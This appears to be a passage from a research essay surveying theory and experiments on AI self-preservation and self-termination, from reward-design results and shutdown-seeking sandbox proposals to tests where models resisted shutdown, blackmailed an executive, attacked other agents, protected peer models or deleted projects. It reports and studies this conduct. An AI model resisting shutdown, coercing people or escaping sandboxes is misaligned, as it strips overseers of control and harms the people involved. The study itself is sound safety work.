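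Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to survive altogether by training simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect a second coin only in the longer game. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent that is neutral about length presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. Thorstad regards this as a large sacrifice for safety. The same neutrality would stop the agent from resisting shutdown, so whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent would be to resist without it.

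### How a means can become an end

All these arguments treat survival as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a way an agent could come to value survival for its own sake, without natural selection.

Their explanation starts with how people teach a system what they want. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out why. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods of learning a reward from such choices don't distinguish between these two reasons, so the learned reward can be high for things that people value only because of what they lead to.

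A small mistake of this kind can be disastrous. Suppose an agent starts in a lobby, where each attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time. It then passes through a corridor with a reward of −1, reaches a room with a reward of 20, and returns to the lobby. A round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the learned reward for the corridor is +1, because people were always pleased to see the agent there. Under the learned reward, completing rounds earns about 0.21 a step, while standing in the corridor earns 1. The agent therefore stays in the corridor and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the lowest possible.

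Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect in a three-state world like this one, if the prize is large enough and hard enough to revisit. They also cite an experiment in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. Human feedback had made the top of the ladder rewarding, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

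The same thing could happen with shutdown. If people want an agent to shut itself down, they will probably approve of steps towards it, such as saving its files and closing its programs. An agent that learned to value those steps for their own sake could keep repeating them and never finish, because shutdown would end the reward. This example is hypothetical, and the proof covers only the small world. But the mechanism resembles how natural selection made people like food itself, and it shows that training could produce something like a final goal of staying on even if the developers wanted the opposite.

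### Death as the end of reward

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when an idealised agent would seek its own end. The agent repeatedly chooses an action and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The paper defines death as the absence of any further percepts, which leaves the agent with nothing to respond to, so it stops acting.

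Normally, the probabilities of everything an agent might perceive next add up to 1. Martin and colleagues allow them to add up to less, and interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If an action leads to one percept with probability 0.6 and another with 0.3, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying. Mathematicians call this incomplete set of probabilities a *semimeasure*.

The researchers then prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state the agent can never leave, in which every reward is zero. The expected value of a plan is the sum of its possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability and a discount. After death, the agent adds nothing to this sum in the first version and only zeros in the second. It therefore behaves as if death had a value of zero, even if nobody specified that value in its design.

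Two theorems follow for an agent that knows exactly how its world works:

- If no reward is ever negative, and some action has a value other than zero, the agent avoids certain immediate death. That action must be worth more than zero, and death is worth exactly zero.
- If every reward is negative, the agent takes any action that leads to certain immediate death. Every other action is worth less than zero.

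A reward scale from 0 to 1 therefore makes death the worst possible outcome, while a scale from −1 to 0 makes it the best. The agent can be equally intelligent in both cases and have the same preferences about what happens while it is alive.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every reward usually doesn't change which plan is best, but it can when the agent affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose we add *c* to the reward at each step, without discounting. If every episode lasts *T* steps whatever the agent does, every plan's total rises by *cT* and the best plan stays the best. If the agent can affect when the episode ends, each plan gains *c* times its own expected length, so a positive *c* favours long episodes and a negative *c* favours short ones.

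Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a reward of −0.1, and ends in a prize of 10 with probability *p*. The agent can instead end the episode at once for a reward of −1. Carrying on has an expected total reward of 10*p* − 2, so the agent ends the episode when *p* is below 0.1. Adding 0.2 to the reward for each step makes it +0.1. Carrying on then has an expected total reward of 10*p* + 2, which is greater than −1 for every possible *p*, so the agent never ends the episode early.

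The result is different if the agent can abandon the task but must then wait through the remaining steps, receiving the same reward for each.

| Reward per step | What stopping does | Value of carrying on | Value of stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Ends the episode | 10*p* − 2 | −1 | Stops if *p* is below 0.1 |
| +0.1 | Ends the episode | 10*p* + 2 | −1 | Carries on |
| −0.1 | Abandons the task only | 10*p* − 2 | −3 | Carries on |
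| +0.1 | Abandons the task only | 10*p* + 2 | +1 | Carries on |

When the length is fixed, continuing is better than stopping by 10*p* + 1, whether the reward per step is negative or positive. The constant matters only when stopping lets the agent skip the remaining steps.

Like Burri's patient, this agent can benefit from waiting for information. Suppose *p* is 0.05, so the agent would normally stop at once, but after two steps it will learn for certain whether the prize is available. Those steps reduce its reward by 0.2. If the prize is available, finishing the task adds 10 − 1.8 = 8.2. If not, the agent can still stop, which subtracts 1. The expected reward from waiting is −0.2 + 0.05 × 8.2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.74, which is better than the −1 from stopping at once. An agent with a poor outlook may therefore keep going for a while, even if it puts no value on its own existence.

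### An agent that cannot learn from its own death

Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that must learn which world it is in. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, which makes it impossible to build. They found that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a danger.

An agent might start out thinking it equally likely that its world is safe or that it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. It is certain to survive 20 steps in the safe world but has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of doing so in the dangerous one. If it survives 20 steps, it should therefore lower its probability that the world is dangerous to about 11%. This is sound reasoning from its own experience, but an agent in the dangerous world will never observe its own death, the event that would correct it. An agent that always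 stays away from a cliff, by contrast, can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

An agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it. Animals avoid this problem because they can inherit a fear of heights without any of their ancestors having learned from a fatal fall. An artificial agent could get similar caution from its designers or from records of other agents' failures, but a strong preference for survival wouldn't give it that caution.

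The researchers warn against assuming that all agents will behave like their idealised ones. Their agents also want reward by definition, which may not be true of a trained system. But the point about constants still applies to real training, because training can strengthen the habit of ending episodes early whether or not the system wants reward.

### The same bias in imitation learning

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this bias in methods that train an agent to copy an expert. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent's reward for each action depends on *D*, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from the expert. These methods implicitly assign zero reward after the episode ends.

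One common formula for the reward is −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative, so the agent gains by making the episode longer. This can work well for a simulated robot that has to keep walking without falling over, but it works badly when the expert was trying to finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert takes one step to a second square and another to the goal, earning 0.3 and 0.477. An agent that goes back to the first square before finishing earns almost nothing for the step back, but earns the 0.3 twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total is about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's route.

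Another common formula, log *D*, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. A third can give rewards of either sign, but they tend to be negative at the start of training, when the agent's clumsy actions are easy to recognise. Agents trained this way often learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert.

To correct this, Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that the discriminator can account for whether the expert would have ended the episode there. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and argues that this remedy still has trouble when an episode can end in several ways and only some complete the task.

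These agents differed only in their reward formulas, and presumably none of them understood what an ending is. An observer might still describe one as clinging to life and another as self-destructive.

### Agents designed to stop

Programmers can also design an agent to end itself. In *Suffering due to self-needs*, Hyvärinen imagines many AI agents sharing processors. Terminating one that is achieving nothing would free computing power for the others. He suggests that the agent could evaluate its own performance and decide whether to end itself. It could first wait in case its circumstances improved, and end itself only if the task seemed impossible.

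Hyvärinen compares this to the hypothesis that suicide can benefit the relatives of someone who burdens them. The case for termination is much simpler for software. Suppose an agent produces 2 units of value an hour on a processor where another agent could produce 5. If both agents care only about the total, the less productive one should stop, and the benefit need not be discounted by relatedness as it is in Hamilton's rule. Hyvärinen thinks an agent may be unable to learn this behaviour for itself. That seems true of an agent with only one life, but imitation learners learn to end episodes, because their weights persist between episodes.

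Martin and colleagues suggested using self-termination for safety. If an agent's rewards were all negative, it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledged that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that a relatively safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed the idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025). According to Conitzer, they discuss arrangements in which an agent would gain access to a shutdown button by developing dangerous capabilities, and others in which people would offer it access in exchange for completing tasks.

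Conitzer proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of being helpful. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner sandbox is only strong enough to hold a system that its developers would consider safe. A simple, reliable off button sits outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one, which is much stronger. A system too weak to reach the button does useful work, while a dangerously capable one breaks out of the inner sandbox, presses the button and stops.

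For this to work, every dangerous ability has to give the system a quick way to get itself shut down. For example, developers who worry that a system could gain unrestricted access to the web could set up a public website, tell the system about it, and arrange for a single visit to trigger shutdown. If they worry about manipulation, they could let the system trigger shutdown by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating the developers.

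The system also needs a reason to work while it cannot escape. Suppose it values shutdown at 100 and an hour of useful work at 1. If an hour of trying to escape has less than a 1% chance of success, working is the better choice. But if shutdown had absolute priority, even a tiny chance would be worth pursuing, and the system might never do any work. Conitzer thinks developers could get the system to give up on escaping soon, at least for a good while.

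He acknowledges that the plan could fail in several ways. A system that wants only to be off might choose a destructive way to achieve this, or create other AI systems to keep it off. It might delay its shutdown while it changed the world to make success more certain. It might also help similar systems shut down, reasoning that if it does, they will probably do the same for it. Thornley's theorem suggests that an agent that prefers to be off also has a reason to make people press the button, and frightening them might be effective.

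People could also undermine the plan. If a system shut itself down, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, and repeat this until the system was dangerous and could no longer reach the button. Or society might come to depend on a system that worked for years and then found a way to shut itself down.

Conitzer lists the assumptions under which the plan would guarantee that developers never create a dangerous system. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system with abilities between the two before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. He calls these assumptions strong and presents the plan as a possible addition to other safety methods.

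The plan also depends on giving the system the intended goal. Marklund and colleagues' example shows that rewarding progress towards shutdown could produce a system that prefers to keep making progress. Self-termination is a coherent goal for an intelligent agent, but developers may find it no easier to give a system that goal than any other.

### A mind without a bias towards existence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligent AI that knows far more than we do about conscious experience and sincerely wants to help us. It concludes that the lives of sentient creatures on Earth contain much more suffering than they realise, that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and that nobody can suffer from not existing. It therefore decides that future conscious beings would be better off never coming into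 existence. *Anti-natalism* is the view that coming into existence is bad. Its supporters generally oppose having children but do not call for anyone's death.

In Metzinger's story, people cannot accept this conclusion because of their *existence bias*. He claims that natural selection has made us willing to do almost anything to prolong our existence, even when this is irrational. A fully rational superintelligence would lack this bias, so it would have no difficulty ending itself if it saw good reasons to, or no good reasons to continue.

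Metzinger presents the story as a way to think about our values and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He accepts that its premise about suffering might be false, or that we could perhaps make it false. For instance, the AI might help people change their brains so that their lives became clearly worth living, although wild animals would still suffer.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor sees substantial merit in the concept of existence bias but thinks Metzinger's scenario leaves out something essential. Before an AI could work out what is ethical, its makers would have to decide what they meant by "ethics", and different decisions could lead to different conclusions. If the AI inferred people's values from their behaviour, it would find that they value staying alive and would never count this as a bias. If it asked what better-informed and more consistent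 versions of those people would want, it might reach Metzinger's conclusion, but it would have to choose among many ways of resolving their inconsistencies.

Gloor also objects to judging lives only by how much suffering and happiness they contain, because people care about their projects and what gives their lives meaning. Someone might knowingly accept a good deal of suffering to finish a book or raise a child. Evolution also produced our love for our children, and the origin of a desire doesn't show whether it is worth having. An AI that dismissed this preference as a product of evolution would therefore be making a moral judgement.

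Gloor's objection also applies to how an AI views its own existence. Removing its existence bias would remove one reason to continue without giving it a reason to stop. A mind that wanted above all to prevent suffering might end itself if its existence caused more suffering than it prevented, but might keep running for centuries if it could still help. The sand-counter has no existence bias either, and it would keep running until it had counted the beach or a faster machine was available to do the counting.

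## How language models behave when facing shutdown or repeated failure

Natural selection shaped the people whose writing language models learn from, though it never acted on the models themselves. People who want to live write about danger, escape and grief. A model that learns to predict their words has to learn how someone under threat talks and what they are likely to do next. It might therefore act as if it wanted to live, even if nothing in its history favoured models that survived. It might also reproduce despair, because people write a lot about giving up.

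This route from fitness to the goals of AI systems is indirect, and much can change along the way. Text exaggerates how often people fight for their lives, because writers dwell on events like attempted murder and rarely describe uneventful days. Writers also invent machines that fear death, such as HAL 9000, and a model trained on such stories can learn that fear as a typical trait of AI systems.

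In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that models usually cooperate because most recorded human interactions are cooperative. They say that when a model has power over someone, few alternatives and a threat to its operation, it does what people have done in that position, which includes threats and coercion. They think it is a mistake to call this behavior pathological. Their account fits many cases after the fact but predicts little. Human text also describes soldiers who obey fatal orders and employees who retire gracefully, so imitation could explain a model that accepts shutdown just as well as one that resists it.

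### The assistant as a character

A model may imitate different people depending on the character it is playing. After the first phase of training, a language model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice. Developers then train it to respond as an assistant. On one view, this assistant is a character the model has built from its training text, including text about AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about villains such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations.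 The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would always help with a wide range of goals.

| What the model had read | Bad choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
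|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the models that chose badly 45% and 51% of the time may have had hardly any preference. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI clearly had one, and it extended to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. Much of the difference between the models remained after they were trained as assistants. When a prompt then asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, this model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

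After the same assistant training, though, the model first trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one first trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The test also measures only which action a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, and a model with real tools might act differently. Still, the researchers changed only the early training text, so their experiment is better evidence for imitation than any observation of a finished model.

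The earliest studies of self-preservation also used questionnaires. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, reports that Perez and colleagues (2023) found that stated preferences for keeping their goals were stronger in larger models, and that stated preferences for avoiding shutdown were stronger in models with more training on human feedback. Those models are now several generations old. Later researchers gave models tasks and observed their behavior.

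### Energy, poison and treasure

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of creatures competing for food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, and the prompt contained no goal. Moving used two units of energy and staying put used one, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could collect food, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

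When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. But the prompt listed reproduction among a handful of possible actions, and each agent's status report named its parent and descendants. These cues could easily have led the model to treat reproduction as the goal of the exercise.

In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have attacked only five times.

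Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of its trials. The researchers think GPT-4o's change suggests that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when nothing seemed to be at stake. Imitation explains the change equally well. People in stories about starvation fight over the last of the food, and a model told that it is in a game would imitate a different kind of story.

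The researchers also told agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. In another version, the researchers warned agents in the prompt that the route crossed poison and that stepping on it would soon kill them. Compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the poison every time.

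The agents that stayed out seem to have put survival ahead of their task, though some may have judged the task impossible, since the prompt didn't say whether the poison would kill an agent before it reached the treasure. The results don't suggest that a survival instinct grows with ability. The models that always entered the poison were among the largest, and two of them, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, also never attacked another agent.

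Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival habits that models learn from human writing. Their explanation is plausible, but unlike Tice and colleagues, they didn't vary the models' training data.

### A maths test that ends early

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, set up a more direct conflict between finishing a task and shutting down. In the 2026 version of their study, as Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

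Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt them. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction explicitly covered unfinished problems, and 2% when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

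Chin reports that Grok 4 resisted shutdown about 90% of the time despite strengthened instructions, which is very different from the results Palisade published in October 2025. The two accounts may be based on different wordings of the instruction. In both, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test to find out why models resist shutdown. They used a stricter measure, under which the model complied only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

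| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

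OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearest instructions, with or without the threat of replacement. Gemini's written reasoning suggests it was confused. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle came up in a third of the runs where Gemini had no warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after a warning.

These results count against a strong survival drive, which should have been clearest when Gemini faced deletion. They are consistent with a model trying to finish its task when it is unclear which instruction takes priority. However, Chin reports that Palisade found more resistance when models were told they would never run again. A weak preference for survival could affect behavior only when the instructions are vague. At least one Palisade researcher has nevertheless agreed that the resistance comes largely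 from something like a drive to complete tasks.

People who accept that explanation disagree about how reassuring it is. Some think that if resistance comes from an assigned task, developers can limit it by putting clear priorities in the prompt. Others reply that a model could work out in each new task that staying on would help, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that nobody can forbid every harmful shortcut in advance. The tests support the first group's view for today's models and this particular conflict. They cannot show what would happen if a model had acquired its goal in training rather than from a prompt, because a prompt might not override such a goal.

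The idea that models resist shutdown in order to finish their tasks fits another experiment less well. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail the executive. Most still did so in a version where they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted what they had read about the replacement. The researchers suspected that the behavior had several causes.

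Imitation is a plausible explanation for the blackmail, since blackmail is an obvious next step in a story where a threatened employee has proof of an affair. But Chin reports that Claude blackmailed more often when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it suspected a test. This makes it less likely that the model was knowingly acting out a story.

Models also sometimes act to keep other models running. Neither a drive to finish a task nor a wish to survive obviously explains this. Research at the University of California, reported by Fortune (2026), found more of this behaviour when models knew that other models existed. One proposed explanation is that models copy the human wish to protect loved ones and even strangers. The researchers also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents.

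### Requests to stop during ordinary work

A maths test that suddenly threatens to shut a model down looks like a trick, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore inserted requests to stop into records of agents partway through programming jobs, and recorded what the model did next. They tested seven models on 50 jobs from each of two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 from a collection of real developers' sessions. They used six kinds of request at ten points in each job, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from their operator by verifying a digital signature.

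The agents failed to comply with requests to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the real sessions. The researchers also tested a version in which the agent could not check who had sent the request. In another version, they hid a fake request in the data the agent was reading, so the agent should have kept working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

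| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Claude Fable 5 obeyed all of the requests that it could check, ignored nearly a quarter of those that it couldn't, and stopped for only one of the fakes. This looks like caution about who is giving the orders, since a wish to keep running would be just as strong when the model knew that the request was genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very obedient in the first two columns, but it also stopped for most of the fakes.

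Caution doesn't fully explain the failures to comply, since 60.8% of those in the real sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In some of their explanations, the models put the task first or said that it was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received a message to stop because it had almost used up its computing budget, it decided to hurry and apply its fix.

Comparing the shutdown requests helps separate a wish to finish the job from a wish to survive. With the signature check available, the request that produced the fewest failures in all three collections said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes. Cancellation leaves no job to finish, but a model that wanted to keep running would lose as much from this shutdown as from any other. On SWE-bench, failures also rose from 0.3% near the start of a job to 1.2% near the end. On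 Terminal-Bench, they peaked around the middle and then fell, so being close to finishing doesn't always make failures more likely.

Both the models and the tests differ from those in Schlatter's study, so the low overall rates don't show that resistance has declined since then. Biyani and colleagues tested only whether a model accepts a request once it arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

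### Despair after repeated failure

By contrast, users of Google's Gemini models reported in 2025 that when Gemini couldn't fix a programming problem, it sometimes called itself a failure and gave up, and in some cases deleted the whole project. A drive to finish tasks is unlikely to explain why a model would delete its own work. Google called the behaviour a bug and said it was working on a fix.

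In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to reproduce this by giving nine models impossible number puzzles and ordinary questions, and rejecting every answer up to seven times. Another model rated the distress in each response from 0 to 10. More than 70% of the longest conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached 5 or higher. Gemini models also showed raised levels of distress. The figure was below 1% for every model from other developers. In one of its milder responses, Gemma wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and its most extreme responses degenerated into capital letters and rows of sad faces.

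The researchers then compared Gemma with two other open models, Qwen and OLMo, before and after their training as assistants. Each model continued the same partly written responses. All three expressed similar amounts of distress before the training, but afterwards Gemma expressed more and the others less. When the partial response was neutral, 6% of Gemma's continuations expressed strong distress after the training, compared with 2% before it and none for the trained Qwen and OLMo.

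This fits the view that the assistant is a character. Every model seems to learn the language of despair from human text, and later training affects how much of it the assistant uses. Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details of Google's training, so they couldn't identify what had amplified this language.

Gemma's distress was easy to reduce. The researchers made 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, each with one frustrated and one calm response, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. Strongly distressed responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, with no loss of ability in maths or reasoning. The training did much less to help Gemma recover from distress once it had begun. When the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of an extreme breakdown, 38% of its continuations were still strongly distressed.

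### Leaving a conversation

Gemini had no official way to stop trying. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) examines what models do when they can leave a conversation. A model that leaves one conversation goes on working in others, so leaving is closer to walking out of a meeting than to self-termination, but it still shows when a model prefers stopping to continuing.

The researchers replayed real conversations to three open models and let them leave by using a tool, writing a certain phrase, or answering a direct question about whether they wanted to. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. These figures are probably too high, because about 22% of departures in response to the direct question were false positives, and models seem to leave more often when the earlier replies came from a different model. After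 correcting for both, the researchers estimated a range of 0.06% to 7%.

Models left conversations after abuse, harmful requests and disgusting material, and sometimes when a user insisted on playing the assistant. In the case most like Gemini's, a Qwen model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake and it lost confidence in its ability to give accurate information.

Leaving is also different from refusing. Some prompts trick a model into complying with requests it would normally refuse. With such prompts, two Qwen models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with at most 2% without them. The prompts may have suppressed refusal but not whatever led the models to leave.

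Anthropic has given Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, out of concern for the model's possible welfare. According to Ensign and colleagues, Claude should use it only as a last resort, normally after a warning, and never when a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm.

### Choices or malfunctions?

Testing whether a person's behavior is sensitive to payoffs, stable over time and consistent across contexts helps to tell a rational choice from a malfunction. The same tests can be tried on o3's resistance to shutdown and on Gemma's despair.

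OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in most runs when its instructions mentioned only the maths problems, but hardly ever when instructed to allow shutdown. It also complied once it had finished the problems. Under clear instructions, the threat of deletion made no difference, so its resistance seems to have served the task rather than survival.

It is harder to judge whether o3's resistance to shutdown is stable. Hundreds of runs gave similar results, but each one started afresh, so they don't show whether o3 would still resist after hours of work, or after agreeing to stop. They also give little evidence about whether it resists consistently across different kinds of work, because both teams used essentially the same maths test. Biyani and colleagues tried many kinds of work, but they tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, which nearly always stopped. The evidence suggests that o3 was choosing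 actions to complete a task under unclear instructions, and gives little reason to think it has a lasting wish to live.

Gemma's despair also depended on what users said. When the researchers added reassuring messages, average distress in short conversations fell from 4.3 to 2. Some of these messages said that proving a puzzle impossible would count as a win, so Gemma may have been responding to the extra way to win or just to the kinder tone. In the longest conversations, average distress rose from 1.5 after the first answer to 5.5 after the eighth, but Gemma began each new conversation calmly. In this respect, the despair resembles a passing crisis more than a settled preference. It was fairly consistent across subjects, appearing with puzzles, factual questions and matters of opinion.

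But distressed language doesn't show that Gemma preferred to stop. To test that, researchers would have to give it the option to stop after the seventh rejection, and see whether it still did so after learning that the puzzle had no solution. The systematic comparison of models by Ensign and colleagues used single messages, so it doesn't show how models respond to repeated failure. For now, Gemma's despair is better described as a malfunction, at least by the developer's standard. It doesn't help with any task Gemma was given, and a small amount of training nearly removed it.

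### What developers want models to feel

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company is trying to create. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, though Claude may openly disagree. Anthropic also encourages Claude to see itself as different from the AI of science fiction, and to consider what memory and continuity mean for something like itself without assuming that its situation must resemble a human's. The company hopes that Claude can take responsibility for mistakes without excessive anxiety. If this works, Claude will learn about death and failure from human writing without concluding that it must feel about them as humans do.

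OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, focuses more on conduct and forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as ends in themselves.

Some evidence suggests that training of this kind changes behaviour. Chin describes *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 Anthropic study in which researchers trained Claude on explanations of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%, and more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test. This agrees with what Tice and colleagues found in much smaller models. But Anthropic also reported other misconduct in tests of models working on their own, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

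We can't tell from the fall in blackmail how much the constitution's passages about shutdown contributed, because the training covered much else. The same is true of Claude Fable 5's good record on verified requests. Researchers could test the passages' effect directly by training two copies of a model, one with those passages and one without, and comparing how they behave when asked to stop. They would need to observe actions as well as words, because a model could learn to write calmly about shutdown and still keep working after being asked to stop.

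## Natural selection among AI systems

Language models learned about death from the writing of humans, whom natural selection shaped, but selection might also act on the models themselves. People copy AI models, modify them and retire the ones that do badly. If this amounts to natural selection, later models could come to want survival for the same reason animals do, and fitness would then predict their goals.

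### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin named the three requirements usually listed for natural selection: *variation*, *inheritance* and *differential reproduction*, meaning that some variants leave more descendants than others.

Copying a model gives almost perfect inheritance but no variation. A company may run thousands of copies of the same weights on different jobs, but what a copy learns during one job usually disappears unless someone saves it. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples, supplies variation because the new model keeps most of its parent's behaviour but changes some of it. Developers can also train one model to imitate another's output, which passes traits between models that share no ancestor. When a company retires a model, that model becomes less common, but the company usually still has the weights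 and could bring it back.

Together, these practices meet all three conditions. Hendrycks reaches the same conclusion and adds that inheritance doesn't require copying. A company that trains a new model from scratch still reuses the designs, data and training environments that worked last time.

Meeting the conditions doesn't settle which traits will spread. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwin's theory beyond biology, splits the change in a trait's average value into two parts:

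Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E[*w*Δ*z*]/*w̄*.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is an individual's number of descendants, and Δ*z* is how much the descendants differ from their parent. The first part is the effect of selection, as in Grafen's equation for genes, and the second is the effect of changes between generations.

Suppose two models are equally common, and one cuts corners on 10% of its tasks and the other on 30%. Customers like the second model's speed, so 60% of the next generation descends from it. Selection alone would raise the average rate from 20% to 22%. But if developers retrain every new model before release and lower its rate by 5 percentage points, the average falls to 17%, even though selection favours cutting corners.

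### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks expects competition to overwhelm such corrections. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because companies and armed forces that hold back will lose to rivals that don't.

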